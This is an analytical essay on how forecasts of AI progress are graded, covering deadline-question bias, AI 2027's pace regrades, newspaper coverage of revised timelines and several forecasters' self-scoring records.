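Forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low on revenue, which is an exception to the idea that people underestimate the technology and overestimate its effects. One participant in AI Digest's December 2024 survey, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, later found that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. She pointed out that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies, may turn out too high.

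### Deadline questions and the date of grading

In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. The LessWrong review correctly marks this false. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came about nine months after his deadline, while the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result in about 2054. McLau seems to have judged how fast AI was improving at mathematics better than those researchers did. But a grader listing settled predictions in January 2026 would have recorded his failure and left out the survey, because its date was still 28 years away.

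This is a general problem with deadline questions, which can come true early but can fail only at the deadline.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 40 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2030, and that 40 per cent is exactly right. If the chance is the same every year, the number to expect by the end of 2026, a third of the way through, is

100 × (1 − 0.6^(1/3)) ≈ 16

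Suppose that 15 of the 100 events have happened so far and that none of the other 85 forecasts can have failed yet. Anyone who grades only the settled forecasts will find that all 15 came true, although the forecaster gave each only a 40 per cent chance, and will conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious. Now suppose that in 2031 somebody else lists the missed deadlines. That list will include the 60 events that never happened but leave out the 40 that did.

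| Who is grading | Happened | Failed | Apparent verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone counting settled forecasts at the end of 2026 | 15 | 0 | Far too cautious | 0.36 |
| Someone counting all 100 after 2030 | 40 | 60 | Well calibrated | 0.24 |
| Someone listing missed deadlines after 2030 | Left out | 60 | Always wrong | 0.16 |

The Brier score in the last row is the best of the three, because 40 per cent is a fairly good forecast for something that doesn't happen. But ledgers usually count hits and misses instead, often for predictions that had no probability attached, and by that method the forecaster was wrong 60 times out of 60.

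The simplest remedy is to wait until every deadline has passed. A grader who can't wait could compare the 16 events the forecast implied for 2026 with the 15 that happened. This works only if the forecaster gave interim figures, or if it is fair to assume the events were equally likely every year. Questions about a value on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score on 31 December, avoid the problem if nobody grades them early, because the value can turn out to be above or below the forecast.

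Todd graded some of his forecasts early, in a review published ten weeks before the end of 2026, when several of them were due. The best score on a benchmark doesn't fall, so by October a year-end forecast can be shown to be too low, but not yet too high. His revenue forecast, which he thinks may have been too optimistic, was also still open because the year hadn't ended. Grading early probably makes forecasters look somewhat more cautious than they were, but it can't explain a gap as large as 94 per cent against 32.

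### What Hinton and Amodei said

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger lists this forecast as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed, because the number of American radiologists rose 17.3 per cent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

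Hinton's remark contains both advice and a prediction. The advice was bad because hospitals had a shortage of radiologists, which would have been worse if medical schools had listened to him. But the prediction was about how well AI would do the work, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. Employment could rise even if AI became better at reading scans, for instance because cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans. To grade the prediction, someone would have to compare AI with radiologists in 2021 and decide whether "better" covered only reading images or the whole job, including advising other doctors. Hinton was clearly wrong if it covered the whole job.

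Hinton's deadline was also less firm than the usual quotation suggests. In the recording of the talk, he adds that it might take ten years, which would move the deadline from 2021 to 2026.

The ledger used two language models to check its verdict. Neither saw the other's answer, and both agreed with the verdict. Their agreement is some evidence that the headcount figures support the verdict under the ledger's rule, but it doesn't show that the rule fits what Hinton said. According to the ledger, the models did not verify his quotation.

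Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". The ledger and the LessWrong review both mark this as wrong, although the review gave him until September 2025 and the ledger apparently until the end of the year. Neither had a rule from Amodei to apply, and his words allow at least three:

| What "90 percent of the code" could mean | What a grader would need |
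|---|---|
| Nine in ten new lines, everywhere | A count of the world's new code, which nobody has |
| Nine in ten new lines at Anthropic or similar companies | The companies' own records |
| Nine tenths of the work of programming | A study of how programmers spend their time |

The LessWrong review calls the forecast "false in the relevant sense" and says that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. This is reasonable, because if an engineer spent a day working out what a program should do and then had AI type 900 of its 1,000 lines, few people would say that AI had done 90 per cent of the job. But a percentage "of the code" sounds more like a count of lines than a share of the work, so the reviewer has replaced the most literal reading with a more interesting one. Amodei was almost certainly wrong on either measure if he meant all programmers everywhere, but if he meant his own company,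 the verdict could depend on which measure is used.

A critic can avoid this argument by proposing a rule for judging the forecast before the deadline, when nobody knows the outcome. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines what would count as powerful AI and gives it about a 6 per cent chance of arriving on time. The post also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls for a more precise forecast and some intermediate ones.

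### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

The most detailed forecast of the period is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a story, told a few months at a time, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with four others at the AI Futures Project. They included as many numbers as they could so that readers could check them.

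In February 2026 two of the five people who wrote AI 2027 compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction, where 100 per cent means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 50 per cent means half as fast. The overall estimate was about 65 per cent.

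The market value of the leading AI company makes a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, between two and three months later. OpenAI took until October, about six months. The pace is the time the scenario took divided by the time reality took:

pace = 2.4 ÷ 6 = 40% if "June" means the middle of the month, or 2.9 ÷ 6 ≈ 48% if it means the end

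Lifland later gave the figure as 44 per cent, halfway between the two.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Longest coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | Same measurements for both | 104% or 66% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly ahead |
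| Leading company's value | $500bn in June 2025 | $500bn in October 2025 | 44% |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Higher from the start | Known only from estimates | 17% |

The second row has two results because the published graph contained an error. Actual progress was slightly ahead of the curve the model should have produced and a third slower than the published one. A forecast record should use the published curve, even if the corrected one is better evidence of whether the reasoning was sound.

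Graders can also disagree about a single benchmark. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points, from 72 per cent when it was published to 85 per cent. By the authors' figure of 74.5 per cent, the score rose 2.5 points, or 19 per cent of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027*, which an outside reader posted in autumn 2025, used a score of 82 per cent, or 77 per cent of the predicted rise, and judged reality to be only about a month behind the scenario. The higher score came later in the year, and people also disagree about whether to count runs in which an AI tries each problem several times.

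### Weights and a moved starting point

The overall 65 per cent depends on how the authors combined the numbers. According to footnotes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The authors preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent.

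If all seven predictions about computing power were at 100 per cent and the other eight, in four categories, were at 50, the plain average would be 73 per cent, but the average of the five categories would be 60. Averaging by category was a sensible choice, because the post's authors were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what it would allow AI to do. Somebody who thinks computing power drives everything else could just as sensibly use the 75 per cent that the post also gives.

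The 17 per cent in the last row of the table caused more confusion. It concerns "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies' own software researchers. The blog Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17 per cent of the predicted amount, and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied. After they published the scenario, METR released a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The authors therefore decided that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they had thought. They estimated that by the end of 2025 it had only reached the scenario's starting level.

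Revising the starting point can greatly change the measured pace of progress, as an invented example shows. Suppose the scenario begins with AI making researchers 20 per cent faster and has this rise to 50 per cent within a year, a gain of 30 points. A new study then suggests that the true starting figure was zero, and a year later the best estimate is 25 per cent. The speedup has grown by 5 points from the original starting figure, or 17 per cent of the predicted pace, but by 25 points from the corrected one, or 83 per cent.

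Kokotajlo thought the low figure was harsh on the forecast, because uplift had grown about as fast as he expected, but from a lower base. That is a fair defence of the predicted speed, but the forecast was still wrong about the starting level, which makes the scenario's dates too early. Second Thoughts added two corrections to its post. Lifland's own explanation also seems to contain a mistake. He wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83 per cent of the predicted pace.

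The scenario's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. The authors judged most of them to be on pace. They accepted that OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals was too large, since the top American companies were at most about two months apart. They also admitted that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was an easy prediction, because it was already true when they published it. They had also predicted that AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors couldn't decide whether this counted against them, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok's.

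### From 65 per cent behind to five months ahead

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65 per cent to adjust their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power to grow more slowly.

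The estimate of the pace then rose. A note added to the post in July 2026 put it at about 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a fuller regrade, with a range of 70 to 90 per cent depending on the measures and the averaging method. Within a few months, the pace for company valuations alone had risen from 44 per cent to roughly on schedule. Revenue was further ahead of schedule than before. Todd notes that the scenario had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

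Some of the change may come from the method. The AI Futures Project dropped its older predictions from the August grading, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, which would have removed the poor SWE-bench result. That is reasonable in a progress report, but it means the February and August figures don't cover the same predictions. The project's biggest error in August was about how much the public cares about AI. The forecasters had tied this prediction to a particular survey, which showed no increase. Since AI did seem more prominent, they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but the forecast has to be graded on the survey they chose.

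In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). By that measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance by November.

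That result is much less certain than a benchmark score, because the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's range, and the estimate covers only one company. Still, the reversal is striking because it came on a measure so close to uplift, which had scored worst in February.

Even a perfect score up to 2026 would leave the most important part of the scenario untested. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work, and argued that the first could come true without the second. The blog argued that people who expect an explosion and those who expect slower, more complicated change make similar predictions about the period before very capable AI arrives. Lifland disagreed. He expected useful evidence before then, but worried that it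 wouldn't be obvious enough to change people's minds.

### How newspapers reported the changed dates

Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that the doomsday forecast in AI 2027 had moved later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to this coverage and lists the mistakes made by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post.

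Some of the articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. It was the year they thought most likely, known as the mode, but they gave later years a greater chance altogether. Here is an invented forecast of the same shape:

| | Before 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | After 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving then | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 45% |
| Chance of arriving by then | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | |

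The mode is 2027, the most likely single year for the event. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2029. Someone with this forecast thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

Most of the articles compared the old mode with a date from the authors' new model, but that date was not a mode. They also presented the results on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, although these were based on Eli Lifland's assumptions. Lifland's version put superintelligence in July 2034. A reader who compares this with the scenario's 2027 will think Kokotajlo moved his forecast by seven years.

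In April 2025, his median forecast for AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. The newspapers were right that he now expected it later. He had said so himself in November 2025, when he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The authors accepted part of the blame, because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. But a careful reader could have found the doubts from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced the scenario, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors have since put a note about the mode at the top of the scenario and made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default on their website. They also wrote to each publication's contact address, but only one replied, and it denied that anything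 was wrong.

Their correction includes a history of both men's medians, with some guesswork for the early years. For 2018, they found only Kokotajlo's Metaculus forecast of a 30 per cent chance by 2040, from which they inferred a median of perhaps 2070. They found nothing for 2013 to 2017. The later entries mostly quote what he wrote at the time, including a median of 2027 that he held from December 2022 to January 2025.

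The headlines about a delay were soon out of date. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, everyone who wrote the latest update thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed its development. That condition will matter to graders because the group had not been consistent about it before August 2026, and because a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong if governments do step in.

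### Forecasters who keep their own scores

Other forecasters with quite different views have also graded themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of AI led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. It also grades the previous year's predictions, leaving their wording unchanged and publishing a reason for every verdict. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partly right predictions.

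The difference is much larger for the predictions made in 2025, of which two were right, five partly right and three wrong. They score 20 per cent if only fully right predictions count, 45 per cent if partly right ones get half credit, and 70 per cent if those get full credit. The report warns readers to treat its partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion", because its authors decide them.

The report's one-year deadlines let its predictions be judged quickly, but a prediction that comes true after its deadline still counts as a miss. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In a July 2026 analysis, its predictions about companies' products and behaviour scored 75 per cent, while those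 about investment and geopolitics each scored 38 per cent, with only four predictions in each of those two categories. These figures can't measure calibration, because the predictions have no probabilities. By its own account, the report also avoids safe predictions, which probably lowers its score.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people expect too much of AI and robots too soon. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every New Year's Day since. In many of them he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, such as 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

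A prediction like this, that something won't happen before a given date, can fail on any day but can't succeed until the date arrives. A grader who counts only settled predictions will therefore record nothing but failures for the sceptic at first, while one who counts each year without a robot dog as a success will give Brooks 30 successes for one prediction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar forecast, that human-level AI is about a decade away, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists it as pending, which seems the right treatment.

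Several people have graded the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), and they disagree partly about what he meant. He expected openly available models to fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. In mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were roughly three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, and far cheaper. A grader who takes "fade" literally will call the prediction wrong, while one who thinks Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary will call it right.

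The literal reading seems fairer, because his advice to lock down the laboratories assumes that secrecy would give the United States a lasting advantage, and a few months is too short to count as lasting. Others reply that a lead of a few months could still decide an arms race. The two sides could agree now on what would change the verdict, such as a gap that grows to more than 18 months and stays there.

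The verdict on this essay also depends on when it is graded. Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. In March the most generous count was around $60 billion, so his figure looked much too high. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion by July. Whether that makes the forecast correct depends on whether Aschenbrenner meant a single company or the whole industry.

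His best-known prediction, that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, was still open in early December 2026. Some scorecards label such predictions "on track", as the AI Forecast Ledger does for a superhuman coder by 2027. That label is the grader's own forecast, and readers could check it only if it came with a probability and a rule for judging whether it was right.
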